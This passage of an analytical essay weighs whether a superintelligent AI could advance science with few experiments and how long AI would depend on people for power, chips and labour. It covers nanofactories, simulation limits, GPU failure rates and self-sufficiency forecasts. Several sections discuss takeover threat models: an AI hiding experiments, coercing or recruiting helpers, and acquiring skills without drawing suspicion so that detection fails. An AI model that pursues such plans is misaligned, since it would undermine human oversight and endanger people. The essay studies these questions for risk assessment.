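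According to Newton, two apples attract each other. If they weigh 100 grams each and are half a metre apart, the force is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which accelerates each apple by 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ metres per second squared. (titotal's figure for the acceleration is about ten times too small, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Over three frames of ordinary video, about a fifteenth of a second, each apple would move towards the other by less than a thousandth of the width of an atom. A gentle breeze would push on it billions of times harder. The webcam would show two apples falling side by side.

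The apple's fall has many possible explanations. The camera might be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull equally on everything. Newton's explanation requires an unseen object more than 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple, so it isn't the simplest guess for a viewer who doesn't know about the Earth. Evidence for Einstein's theory over Newton's is much harder to find. Astronomers found some by tracking Mercury, whose orbit drifts from Newton's prediction by about a hundredth of a degree per century.

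Yudkowsky's wording is more modest than the claim titotal refutes. A mind can invent a theory without any evidence for it, as mathematicians did with the curved geometry that Einstein later used. titotal acknowledges this reading but replies that what matters is whether the AI could use what it had learned. This seems right, because a list of a billion possible theories that included general relativity would not help anyone build a satellite.

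A real AI could look up general relativity, as titotal acknowledges. But it would need new observations to learn things that nobody has yet written down, such as how an untested material behaves. Those observations also have to isolate the effect being studied. To measure the gravitational attraction between objects in a laboratory, Henry Cavendish needed lead balls of about 160 kilograms, a very sensitive balance and an enclosure that kept out even slight draughts.

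### Machines built atom by atom

*That Alien Message* ends with the humans escaping into the aliens' universe, in about three days of alien time. They solve its version of protein folding, order materials from its laboratories and persuade a stranger to mix some vials. The contents assemble themselves into tiny machines, which build better machines.

People who expect superintelligence to overcome practical limits often cite molecular machines, because such machines could replace human factories. The engineer Eric Drexler proposed building things molecule by molecule, with tiny versions of the belts, gears and arms in a factory. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a machine that might fit on a desk, run on electricity and turn simple fuels such as natural gas or propane into products with every atom in its planned place. Some designs could copy themselves. If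 a one-gram machine and its copies each made one copy a day and never ran short of materials, together they would weigh about a million tonnes after 40 days.

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) traces what happened when researchers tried to build such a system. The Nanofactory Collaboration, which started in the early 2000s, chose diamond and similar materials because they are strong and stiff. It planned to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of its members worked on theory.

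One of their designs was a tool for placing two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale, the tool has to bond with its load to carry it and then break the bond to release it. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to a wall and then tearing your hand away. In the simulations, the carbon bonded to the surface easily but tended to come away with the tool when it pulled back. A version with germanium atoms at the tip failed in four out of five simulated attempts, and a silicon version failed every time. In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium version succeeded every time, which titotal found surprising. Two of these tools would also stick together if their tips touched.

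Only one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, joined the project. It spent ten months on diamond and got a few blurred images. Moriarty told titotal that the main difficulty was the microscope's tip. On silicon, researchers can restore a damaged tip by pushing it gently into the surface. Diamond is too hard for this, so they have to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The team switched to silicon and eventually made a tiny switch that worked by mechanical force.

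Ten months of work by one team is weak evidence about what is possible, but it shows that a design can look promising on a computer while a problem outside the calculation stops the project. The team couldn't learn how to put carbon on diamond because they couldn't see whether they had succeeded.

Chemists have had more success with other kinds of molecular machine. They have made an arm that picks up a smaller molecule and sets it down elsewhere when they change the acidity of the liquid around it. They have also built "nanocars" that reach 300 nanometres an hour, a speed at which crossing a finger would take about eight years. Living cells are the best evidence that self-copying machines are possible, since they already copy themselves. But a bacterium can't build arbitrary objects to order, and its existence doesn't show that a diamond factory would work.

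titotal guesses that diamond nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they are possible at all. Daniel Kokotajlo replied underneath the post that the current pace is beside the point, because the work might fall to a million superintelligences. He put the chance that they could make some very powerful nanofactory within a few years at about 50%, but only 5% for one made of diamond-like material. He admitted that he had made up the 50%, and thought titotal's numbers were no better founded.

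Kokotajlo and titotal disagree less about physics than a reader might infer from these numbers. Both are at least 95% confident that something more impressive than a bacterium could copy itself. But in Kokotajlo's scenario the AIs have an obedient nation of human helpers, and titotal asks why AIs with that much control over people would need nanotechnology. An AI that had to work in secret would have fewer helpers and could run fewer experiments, which Kokotajlo agrees would make the project harder.

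### What simulation can and can't do

An AI with enough computing power might try to skip the laboratory by simulating matter from the laws of physics. titotal, whose own research relies on such simulations, argues that an exact calculation is out of reach because every electron affects every other. If a program represents the positions of *N* electrons on a grid with *K* points in each direction, it has to store

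$$K^{3N}$$

numbers. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the basic unit of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. With just ten grid points in each direction, the program would need 10⁸⁴ numbers, more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists get around this with methods that treat the electrons more simply. A fast one, the local density approximation, treats each small region as if it were part of an even soup of electrons. The work grows roughly as *N*³. A method called GW describes the electrons' effects on one another more accurately, but the work grows roughly as *N*⁴. Suppose that the fast method takes one minute for 100 electrons on a 128-core computer, and that each step of GW costs the same as a step of the fast method:

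| Electrons | Fast method | GW |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 2 years |
| 10,000 | 2 years | 19,000 years |

A computer a million times faster would cut the 19,000 years to a week. But it could handle only two more electrons in the exact calculation, because each extra electron multiplies the amount of data by a thousand.

Slower methods still produce errors. A common test is a material's band gap, a range of energies that its electrons cannot have, which determines properties such as the colour of an LED. The fast method often gives less than half the true value. In a 2006 comparison, an advanced version of GW, one of the slower methods, was off by 7% for calcium oxide, 8% for diamond and 11% for zinc oxide. A superintelligence might find better approximations, since the count of 10⁸⁴ applies only to the brute-force method, but it would need measurements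 to learn which ones to trust.

Even an exact calculation would describe an ideal crystal, but a real piece of silicon has impurities that depend on who made it and how. An AI would have to measure those impurities or design something that works regardless of them.

Simulation is still very useful for avoiding unnecessary experiments. Researchers looking for a new material might start with 10,000 candidates, use a rough calculation to discard 90%, then use a slower one to discard 90% of the rest. That leaves 100 to make and test. A better simulator might leave ten, which would save a great deal of time, but researchers would still need a laboratory to make and test those ten.

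Machine learning can sometimes make physical predictions without simulating the underlying physics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins much better than earlier methods that tried to model the forces between their atoms. It learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring. This supports Yudkowsky's view that existing data contain far more information than people have extracted, but it also shows that an apparently theoretical breakthrough can depend heavily on past experiments. No similar collection of measurements exists for machines that nobody has built.

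### Amodei's middle view

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, agrees that intelligence would speed up science enormously but doubts that it could do so without limit. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines millions of AIs, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and asks what would hold them back. Extra intelligence might achieve little when something else is scarce, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little by hiring more pilots.

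| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | How intelligence might help |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Find tests that don't need live animals |
| Missing data | Particle physicists can't choose between their theories | Build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Inherent complexity | The motion of three bodies under gravity | Very little |
| Human constraints | Laws on clinical trials, reluctance to change habits | Improve the rules or make trials less necessary |
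| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Not at all |

Amodei expects these factors to limit AI severely at first and less over time, as it finds ways around them. He guesses that AI could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He is open to the idea of 1,000 years' progress in that time, but very sceptical of 100 years' progress in one year, though both would mean working at least 100 times as fast as people. He doubts the one-year figure because researchers have to repeat some experiments a certain number of times, and each round depends on the last, which creates a fixed delay.

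A simple formula makes this clearer. Let *W* be the years that people would take, *s* the speed-up for work that AIs can accelerate or share out, and *L* the delay that they can't avoid. The total time is then

$$T = L + \frac{W}{s}.$$

Suppose *L* is five years and *s* is 200. A thousand years of progress would take ten years, but a hundred years of progress would still take five and a half. Adding more AIs would raise *s* without changing *L*. How soon an AI could invent something decisive therefore depends largely on *L*, and Amodei doesn't give a value for it.

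His case for a large speed-up rests on how biologists have made their biggest discoveries. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress. The same few people often make several of them, which suggests skill more than luck. Scientists had also known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence against viruses, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. A cleverer reader of the evidence might have realised sooner. But CRISPR's importance is easier to see in hindsight. In 1990 it was one of thousands of oddities, most of which probably led nowhere.

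Amodei's forecast assumes that the AIs obey the law and don't want to harm anyone. An AI that wanted control wouldn't need approval for a new drug, so it would face fewer human constraints. But it would have to hide its experiments or take over the laboratories first. His estimate for medicine may therefore be too slow for a hostile AI with plenty of equipment and much too fast for one without any.

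### Getting more from each experiment

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that even very fast thinkers sometimes have to wait for results. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare research to a shopping trip that takes two hours of travel by horse and one hour of choosing groceries. A car ten times as fast would cut the trip from three hours to 1 hour 12 minutes, because the shopping would still take an hour. But they argue that in real experiments, a clever planner can also shorten the part that seems fixed.

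One suggestion is to run many quick, unreliable tests at once instead of a single slow one. Another is to combine several experiments and use extra computing power to separate their results. An AI could also build something that works whichever theory turns out to be true, as GPS engineers did when they planned for satellite clocks to run either with or without Einstein's relativistic correction. This works well when there are two possibilities, but twenty unknowns with two possibilities each would require preparing for about a million combinations.

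Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI could build better tools. Instead of ordering many drugs one at a time, it might ask a laboratory to make a single bacterium with the genes to produce them all. The bacterium might even take instructions by radio. Such a tool could save years, but somebody would first have to get it to work, probably through the same slow experiments it was meant to replace. Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that one slow project might speed up a hundred later ones. The Human Genome Project was a somewhat similar case, since improved methods and equipment let its researchers map most of the genome in the project's last two years.

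Space probes show that people can often get a complicated machine right without trial flights. Engineers can't easily repair a probe near Saturn, so they think much harder before launch than software developers do before releasing an update. But they build probes mostly from parts they have already tested on Earth. A first molecular factory would have far fewer tested parts. If it depended on 100 new steps, each with an independent 99% chance of working first time, the whole factory would have only about a 37% chance of working first time.

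Yudkowsky and Soares's favourite example is Einstein. They say that scientists took eight years to test general relativity on new data, and that this didn't hold up any real progress because the theory already explained the drift in Mercury's orbit. The wait was actually about three and a half years, from November 1915, when Einstein completed the theory, to the eclipse of May 1919, when astronomers tested it. Their argument still holds with the correct dates. Einstein needed few new experiments, but only because astronomers had been recording Mercury's position for generations. A superintelligence could do the same wherever people had already collected the right data.

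Some critics think Amodei sets the limits too low. They argue that nobody can be confident a delay is unavoidable when AIs could put more thought into removing it than civilisation has put into any problem so far. They add that the basic laws of physics are short and already known, so a clever enough mind should need few experiments to apply them. The first argument is a good reason to treat any estimate of *L* as provisional. The second is weaker, because the laws don't describe what the world contains. For example, a mind that knew all of physics but had never seen a dog could not work out how a dog's liver breaks down a drug.

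### What AI science achieved in 2026

Mathematics is the easiest field in which to do without experiments. In October 2026, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results that its AI had produced without a laboratory. A mathematician can check a proof by reading it, and a computer can check one written in a formal language. An AI can therefore make thousands of failed attempts without waiting for a physical experiment to finish. Strong results in mathematics suggest that AI will also do well at designing experiments and interpreting data, but they are little evidence of how many experiments it would need.

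Biology is a better test of how far reasoning can replace experiment. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an early result from its new laboratory in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for closer study. One copy found short, repeated pieces of DNA beside two genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The arrangement resembles CRISPR, and Anthropic's first experiments suggest that it might be programmable in a similar way.

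Anthropic says that picking out the 20 genes would have taken an expert weeks or months. The search used up to 20,000 hours of AI time, so the speed came largely from running many copies at once. Claude also searched data that people had already collected. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* notes that earlier studies had found the enzyme, and that Claude apparently contributed by recognising the repeats and a second, unknown protein.

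Even that contribution is in dispute. According to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a group at the University of Copenhagen had spent four years on the same enzymes and had discussed its unpublished findings with Claude. Anthropic denies training Claude on users' conversations. If the denial is true, the result is good evidence that AI can find something in existing data that most experts had missed. If the group's findings reached the model, Claude may only have repeated part of a discovery that took people years. Either way, the system's function is still unknown, human scientists carried out all the experiments, and other scientists had not reviewed the results when Anthropic announced them.

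Automated laboratories could remove some of the remaining delay. Suppose a round of experiments takes a day to plan, a day to set up and five days for cells to grow. Fast AIs and robots might eliminate nearly all of the planning and setup time, but the cells would still take five days to grow. They could run a thousand rounds side by side, but that would help only if the experiments didn't depend on each other's results. Somebody would also have to build the laboratory. Kokotajlo thinks a million superintelligences with willing human helpers might do it in a year or two, while titotal expects it to take longer. Amodei has not ruled out letting Claude operate Anthropic's laboratory equipment, with safeguards.

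### What would settle the matter

Researchers could measure how many successive rounds of experiments an AI needs to reach a goal set in advance, such as an enzyme that works at a certain temperature or a material with a certain band gap. They would give older and newer models the same data and the same laboratory. If the number of rounds kept falling towards one as models improved, that would support Yudkowsky and Soares, but if it levelled off at, say, six, that would support Amodei's idea of an unavoidable delay. Counting all the experiments would be less informative, because an AI can run many at the same time.

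The goals would have to be new as well as difficult, since an AI can find the answers to old problems in its training data. The Copenhagen dispute suggests that, as a further precaution, several laboratories could keep unpublished results secret and ask a model to predict them. Because the model could not have seen the results, this would show how much it could work out from existing evidence.

A useful first test for molecular machines would be much smaller than a factory. An AI would use simulations to design a tool that places a few atoms in a three-dimensional structure, and a laboratory would build the tool and try it once. If it worked, that would be better evidence for Yudkowsky's view than any number of successes in simulation.

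## What AI systems need from people to keep running

For now, an AI has to run on chips in large buildings, and people supply those buildings with electricity, repairs and spare parts. If everybody stopped work tomorrow, some of these supplies would fail within days and others would last for years. Molecular factories might one day make an AI independent of human industry.

| What a data centre needs | Work that people do | When the loss would show |
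|---|---|---|
| Grid electricity | Deliver fuel, balance supply and demand, repair lines | Hours to weeks |
| Backup power | Refuel and service diesel generators | A day or two |
| Cooling | Maintain pumps, fans and chillers | Minutes if the pumps stop, perhaps months if they only miss servicing |
| Working servers | Replace broken parts | Days for a large training run, years for the whole site |
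| New chips | Mine quartz and metals, run chip factories, move goods between them | At once for growth, several years for survival |

Operators differ in how much diesel they store and how well they maintain their pumps, so estimates of how long backup power and cooling would last are rough.

### Electricity would fail first

A grid works only while supply matches demand. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes how a winter storm in Texas in February 2021 raised demand for heating and disabled power plants unprotected against the cold. The grid's operators had to disconnect customers to bring demand down to what the remaining plants could supply. An AI running the control room could order those disconnections as well as a person could.

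Other jobs require people on site. Hackaday's *When The Grid Goes Dark* (2017) explains that devices called reclosers restore power automatically after a temporary fault. After a lasting fault, a larger breaker opens and stays open until technicians clear the cause and close it by hand. Fuses work only once and must then be replaced. Without repair crews, each storm would leave more of the network without power. Some faults also spread, as in the 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States, which began when a power line touched a tree in Ohio.

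Without people, power plants would probably run out of fuel before the power lines failed. The Straight Dope's *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?* cites experts who estimated that gas pipelines in most regions would keep their pressure for one to three days, and that most hydroelectric plants in good condition would last days or weeks. These are informal, untested guesses, but even if the pipeline estimate is ten times too short, gas-fired plants would stop within about a month.

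Small local grids could last much longer. National Geographic describes microgrids that combine solar panels, storage and automatic controls and could supply power with little human attention. But it would be difficult to build one large enough for a big data centre. A 400-watt panel averages perhaps 70 watts over a year, including nights, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need about 14 million panels, as well as batteries for the night.

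### How often AI chips break

Most AI computing runs on graphics processing units (GPUs), usually eight to a server. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, followed 24,000 of them at Meta for 11 months. In the larger of two clusters, the failure rate *r* was 6.5 for every thousand days of server time. A job that uses *N* servers can therefore expect to run for

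$$T = \frac{1}{Nr}$$

days before something fails. With 16,384 GPUs, or 2,048 servers, that is about 1.8 hours. Chips in a training run work in lockstep, so one failure can stop them all. Software then restarts the job on healthy servers from the last saved copy of its progress, while the faulty server waits for repair.

Many failures can be fixed without a technician. In *DumpsterCluster* (2026), a year-long study of 128 old GPUs, restarts fixed 50 of 58 incidents. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) compares automatic and manual restarts on 504 newer GPUs. Automatic restarts rescued 4 of 12 jobs (33%), compared with 12.5% for manual restarts, and cut the typical interruption from 3.3 hours to 1.9. The comparison covers few cases, and the software made about six attempts per job. Still, it suggests an AI could already take over much of the routine work of restarting jobs.

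Estimates of how many chips fail depend heavily on what counts as a failure. Tom's Hardware's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short* calculated a yearly failure rate from 54 days of Meta's Llama 3 training run. For Titan, a supercomputer that ran for nearly seven years, *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 GPUs that had one of two serious errors, and *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* reports over 100,000 GPU-years of total operation.

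| Chips | What counted as a failure | Approximate rate per GPU per year |
|---|---|---|
| 504 B200s | Any recorded failure, including slow servers | 22% |
| 16,384 H100s | GPU or memory fault that interrupted training | 9% |
| 128 second-hand V100s | Broken part that needed replacing | 6% |
| About 19,000 GPUs in Titan | First serious error of two kinds | 4% |

Even the 6% overstates how often GPUs themselves break, because seven of the eight broken parts were ordinary processors or network cards. If 9% of chips failed for good each year and nobody replaced them, half would still work after about seven years, or about eleven years at a 6% failure rate. An unnamed Google architect quoted by Tom's Hardware expects GPUs to last only one to three years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts this, since Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips running at full load. The head of Amazon's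 cloud business said in February 2026 that Amazon had never retired a server with A100 chips, though it could have replaced chips inside those servers.

These rates also depend on human work that an abandoned data centre would lack. Titan's GPUs needed three rounds of rebuilding, two on their mechanical assembly and one on their circuit boards, and their reliability depended strongly on how well the machine removed heat. But an AI with no customers could give its chips lighter workloads, which might reduce how often they need replacing. Kokolis and colleagues suspect that heavier workloads are why Meta's larger cluster replaced GPUs about three times as often as the smaller one. Spare machines would also help, and *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large systems need 5% to 20% extra capacity to absorb GPU failures.

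An untended data centre could probably run a shrinking number of AIs for several years if it had power and cooling, but the urgent problem is keeping the grid running.

### The industry behind the building

Making new chips takes a much longer chain of work. Miners dig very pure quartz, which factories turn into silicon wafers. Chip factories, or fabs, use lithography machines to print circuits on the wafers. Each step has only a few important suppliers, often on different continents, so the chain also needs ships, lorries and people to run them. AI Impacts adds that much of the knowledge exists only in engineers' heads and other organisations have found it hard to copy.

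Losing this industry would immediately stop the AI population's physical growth. The AIs could still make more copies of themselves for a while by shrinking their software, as Cotra points out. After that, each chip that broke would reduce the number of copies that could run.

People also decide what hardware AI gets. In 2026 Texas paused grid approvals for data centres, and there was a shortage of the memory chips that AI processors need. A more capable model could not have removed either obstacle by itself, because grid approvals needed officials' consent and more chips had to come from other companies' factories. Such limits slow the building of new data centres but don't shut down existing ones. Grid operators can, however, disconnect a running data centre, just as they can disconnect homes during a storm.

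### Whether killing everyone would be suicide

Yudkowsky wrote that losing a conflict with a powerful AI looks at least as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. AI Impacts replies that both sides can lose a conflict. If everyone died in a world like today's, the AI would soon stop running too. An AI with long-term plans would therefore have a strong reason to keep people alive until it could replace them.

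AI Impacts accepts that a very capable AI might work out how to run the whole supply chain by itself, but thinks it would be risking its future on skills it had never tested. Testing them first would be hard to hide, because people would notice an AI running a chip factory more easily than one lying about its goals. The AI could also coerce or persuade the workers it needed, but there are many of them, spread all over the world.

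Detection is a weaker safeguard than it seems, because companies want AI to run factories and will pay for it to practice. An AI that learned to maintain a power station at its owner's request would attract no suspicion, and it would still have the skill if it later pursued other goals.

One reader objected that AI Impacts lists the AI's difficulties without trying to solve them from the AI's point of view. The reader thought that an AI would obviously need people for some time, and that the useful question is how long. AI Impacts acknowledges that its argument doesn't cover an AI that doesn't care whether it survives. The argument also doesn't cover an AI that wrongly believes it can manage without people.

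### Self-sufficient AI

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, January 2026), a blog post, defines a self-sufficient AI population as one that could keep copying itself indefinitely, along with its chips, power plants, factories and robots. Such a population would have to repair everything that wore out, find new materials when old sources ran short, and prepare for dangers such as solar storms that damage power grids.

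The definition covers what people have installed as well as what AI can do. An AI that knew how to maintain power stations would not count as self-sufficient if people still did the maintenance. Cotra regards this as an advantage. She argues in Planned Obsolescence that chip and AI companies will race to automate their own work, finishing no more than a couple of years after the capabilities exist. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect a much longer delay, especially in power stations and mines, which AI companies don't own.

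In a later post, Planned Obsolescence describes three milestones on the path to full automation. Let *h* be the share of an industry's output that would be lost without its human workers, and *m* the share that would be lost without its machines.

| Milestone | Condition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | *h* < 100% | Machines can produce something without people |
| Parity | *m* > *h* | Losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people |
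| Supremacy | *h* < 0 | Output would rise if people left |

The share of output that would be lost without machines and the share that would be lost without people need not add up to 100%, because people and machines depend on each other. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because tractors don't run farms on their own. AI has reached supremacy in chess, where a human partner can only slow a good program down.

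Cotra applies the milestones of adequacy, parity and supremacy to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, fabs, their suppliers and power plants. She expects adequacy in research within a couple of years and wouldn't be shocked if AI had already reached it. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy one more year after that. She expects the resulting AIs to learn physical skills from far less data, so automating production would mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. She thinks that by the time AI reached supremacy in production, armies would also run on AI, and taking over would be trivial for it.

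Adequacy in production might already be enough for survival on a small scale. If AIs could make *P* chips a year without people, and a fraction *f* of their chips failed each year, their stock would settle at

$$S = \frac{P}{f}.$$

At a 9% annual failure rate, 100,000 new chips a year would sustain a stock of about 1.1 million. That would be a small fraction of today's stock, but it would not fall to zero. To meet Cotra's definition, the AIs would also have to increase *P*.

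However, it will be hard to observe when AIs reach adequacy. A company whose AIs could only just do its research alone would have no reason to test this by taking its human researchers off the work.

### Ten years or fifty

In Asterisk magazine in 2026, Cotra debated these forecasts with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years, and possible within five. Lee thinks there is less than a 10% chance of it within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

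Lee's main reason is that physical businesses grow slowly even when the technology works. Six years before the debate, he visited Starship, a company whose small robots delivered lunches on a university campus. He concluded that the robots would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but they still aren't. Lee didn't know exactly why, but guessed that the causes were repairs, reliability and thin profits.

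He also expects automation to remain incomplete, because it will often be cheaper to have a machine do 95% to 99% of a job and pay a person to do the rest. The remaining tasks are spread around the world, so a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone on site. Cotra expects robots with general skills to take over many of these tasks at once, much as language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing together. She also considers it possible that a superintelligence would instead direct people through laboratory work until it had tiny machines that copy themselves.

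Cotra and Lee disagreed less about a weaker milestone, in which people supply the labour while an AI does the thinking. Cotra imagined workers with cameras on their heads and earpieces that tell them what to do. Both thought this could come years before full self-sufficiency, but Cotra suggested that thousands of people might be enough, while Lee thought it would take something like tens of millions. Cotra separately guessed that tens of millions of people sustain the current AI population. Lee's figure is similar even though it assumes that AI already makes the decisions, so on his view better AI might barely reduce the number of people it needs. Neither of them offered a calculation for these figures.

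### Know-how that nobody has written down

Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip factories. His reason is that thousands of workers in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, or know-how they have never written down, such as which settings keep a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

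Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that AI may also become so good at learning that it can start from the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Lee doubts that automation would be so profitable, since fabs have already automated most routine tasks and might not run much faster without people. Cotra and the interviewer, Clara Collier, answer that the profit would come from building more fabs, because AI companies want more chips than TSMC, the leading manufacturer, can make, and the United States lacks trained workers. Lee agrees that more fabs would be profitable, but suspects that the obstacle is the difficulty of moving Taiwanese know-how abroad.

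If Lee is right about that, companies have more reason to capture the know-how, which supports Cotra's case. His thought experiment is also harsher than the future she expects, in which AI would learn beside the workers for years before anyone disappeared. But some problems appear only when a facility runs at full scale. Lablup describes a data storage fault that slowed 60 servers but had not shown up in tests with two to four. Five companies had to pool their measurements to diagnose it. An AI that took over a fab would face similar problems and might lose weeks of production to each one, however fast it thought.

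### A much simpler chip industry

An AI with no competitors wouldn't have to copy existing industry. Steven Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) that a small team could suddenly discover a new kind of AI that needs very little computing power. In the comments on the post, he imagines that everyone has died and one such AI, as clever as the mathematician John von Neumann, survives on a single chip with a solar panel and two remote-controlled robots. The robots collect more chips and panels from empty houses and data centres, and build more robots from scrap. The AI can then take as long as it likes to learn to make chips.

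Byrnes argues that an AI could make chips with a far simpler supply chain. The most advanced fabs print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using extraordinarily complex machines. Electron beams can draw even finer patterns with much simpler equipment, but too slowly for any business to use them for mass production. An AI that didn't care about cost could fill square kilometres of warehouses with electron-beam machines. If each took a month to finish a wafer, a million of them would still produce over 30,000 wafers a day.

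Byrnes's proposal to use electron-beam machines is a good answer to *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post in which dnhkng claims that nobody can design around the monopoly on ultraviolet lithography. The monopoly matters to companies that have to compete on price. But lithography is only one part of making a chip. The AI would still need pure silicon, vacuum pumps, chemicals and a way to build a million electron-beam machines, and Byrnes doesn't show that all of these would become simpler too.

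His critic in the discussion replied that the AI would never get that far, because the power would fail within two weeks and robots and solar equipment would soon break without modern industry. Byrnes answered that he had included the solar panel so that the AI wouldn't need the grid. Home panels often shut down when the grid does, but he thought a resourceful engineer could rewire them with car batteries and common parts. The critic, who had missed the solar assumption, then conceded that such an AI could rebuild industry, though slowly and with difficulty.

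The measured failure rates mostly support Byrnes on chips. Of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, over a million would still work after thirty years if 9% failed every year, and about six million would at Titan's rate of 4%. These rates come from clean, cooled buildings, so chips in abandoned buildings might fail faster. One solar panel per chip is too few, because each chip would need around 16 to supply the 1.1 kilowatts that OpenAI's data centres draw per H100-equivalent. An AI that runs on one chip could collect 16 panels without serious difficulty, but one that needed a gigawatt data centre would have to connect 14 million before its fuel ran out.

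AI Impacts' argument is therefore strong for AIs that need large data centres, as the leading ones do now, but weak for the very efficient AIs that Byrnes expects. Even those would need working robots and independent power when people died. They would also need nobody left to fight them, because a few survivors could destroy an AI's robots if it had only two.

### Counting the people AI depends on

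Cotra wants somebody to map the whole supply chain and find out how many people could die today without affecting the AIs. Government input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, would be a good start. *AI industrial takeoff* uses them to calculate how fast an automated economy could reproduce its own equipment. Combined with employment figures, the tables could show how many workers contribute, directly or through suppliers, to each year's supply of chips and electricity. That count would include people the AIs could do without, such as a fab's advertising staff. Strikes and lockdowns could help separate them from the workers the AIs need, since they show which absences stop production and how soon.

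The number of people matters more than the share of work that machines do. If an industry would need *W* workers without automation, and machines do a fraction *a* of the work, it needs

$$H = W(1-a)$$

people. Raising *a* from 90% to 99% cuts that number tenfold, but if the industry also grows tenfold, it needs as many people as before. Lee expects roughly this, with nearly complete automation and much greater output. A falling total would be evidence for Cotra. She thinks the risk would change once it reached thousands or hundreds, because an AI might then find enough helpers by threats or recruitment.

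Lee and Cotra would also watch different machines for signs of progress. Lee regards humanoid robots as the best early sign, because specialised machines usually still need a person to load or repair them. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* finds that humanoid output has doubled about every six months, but it started from a tiny base and most of the robots are used for research or publicity. Cotra would count any machine that took over part of the chain, and would expect slower progress if few did.

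Tacit knowledge needs a separate test. A chip company could give an AI the manuals and sensor records for a production line that opened after the AI was trained. The AI would then direct staff who follow instructions but offer no advice. Engineers would record how many faulty wafers the line produced before the AI matched an experienced team, and how often they had to step in. If newer models needed far fewer wafers and less help, Lee's estimate of decades would look too long. If they kept making the same expensive mistakes, the engineers' unwritten knowledge would be as hard to replace as he thinks.

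## How fast robots and automated factories could replace human labour

An AI could do without people only if machines took over their physical work. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how fast that could happen once AI can do all the thinking. Many of the ways an AI might seize control involve commanding new factories and machines, so faster industrial growth would allow an attempt sooner.

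Davidson and Hadshar expect three phases:

| Phase | What does the physical work | Estimated speed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed labour | People following an AI's instructions | Output rises about tenfold | Gaps between average and top workers and firms |
| Robot factories | Machines that build more machines | Doubles about once a year at first | The output of US factories and the price of a humanoid robot |
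| Tiny machines | Self-copying machines far smaller than today's | Could double in days or weeks | How fast fruit flies and rats breed |

### People directed by AI

In the first phase, an AI directs workers much as Cotra imagined, watching them through cameras and telling them how to work better. It also plans projects and reorganises factories. None of this requires new robots, so it could start before the other phases.

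The tenfold estimate combines three gains. Instructions from AI might make each worker twice as productive, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI might take manual jobs, doubling the number of manual workers. Multiplied together, these gains make a twelvefold increase, which Davidson and Hadshar round down to ten. *The Industrial Explosion* suggests that the increase could happen within a few years.

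That estimate seems too high. Twice as many workers will produce twice as much only if they also have more machines and materials, and top firms often have better equipment, which other firms can't get from advice. But the estimate could also be too low. A reader of the LessWrong copy of *The Industrial Explosion* passes on David Manheim's objection that it assumes workers' abilities follow a bell curve. If a few workers are many times better than average, teaching everyone to work like them would help much more.

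*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested a small part of this idea in a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models of mid-2025. Both groups worked in a laboratory for eight weeks without human guidance. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% in the internet group.

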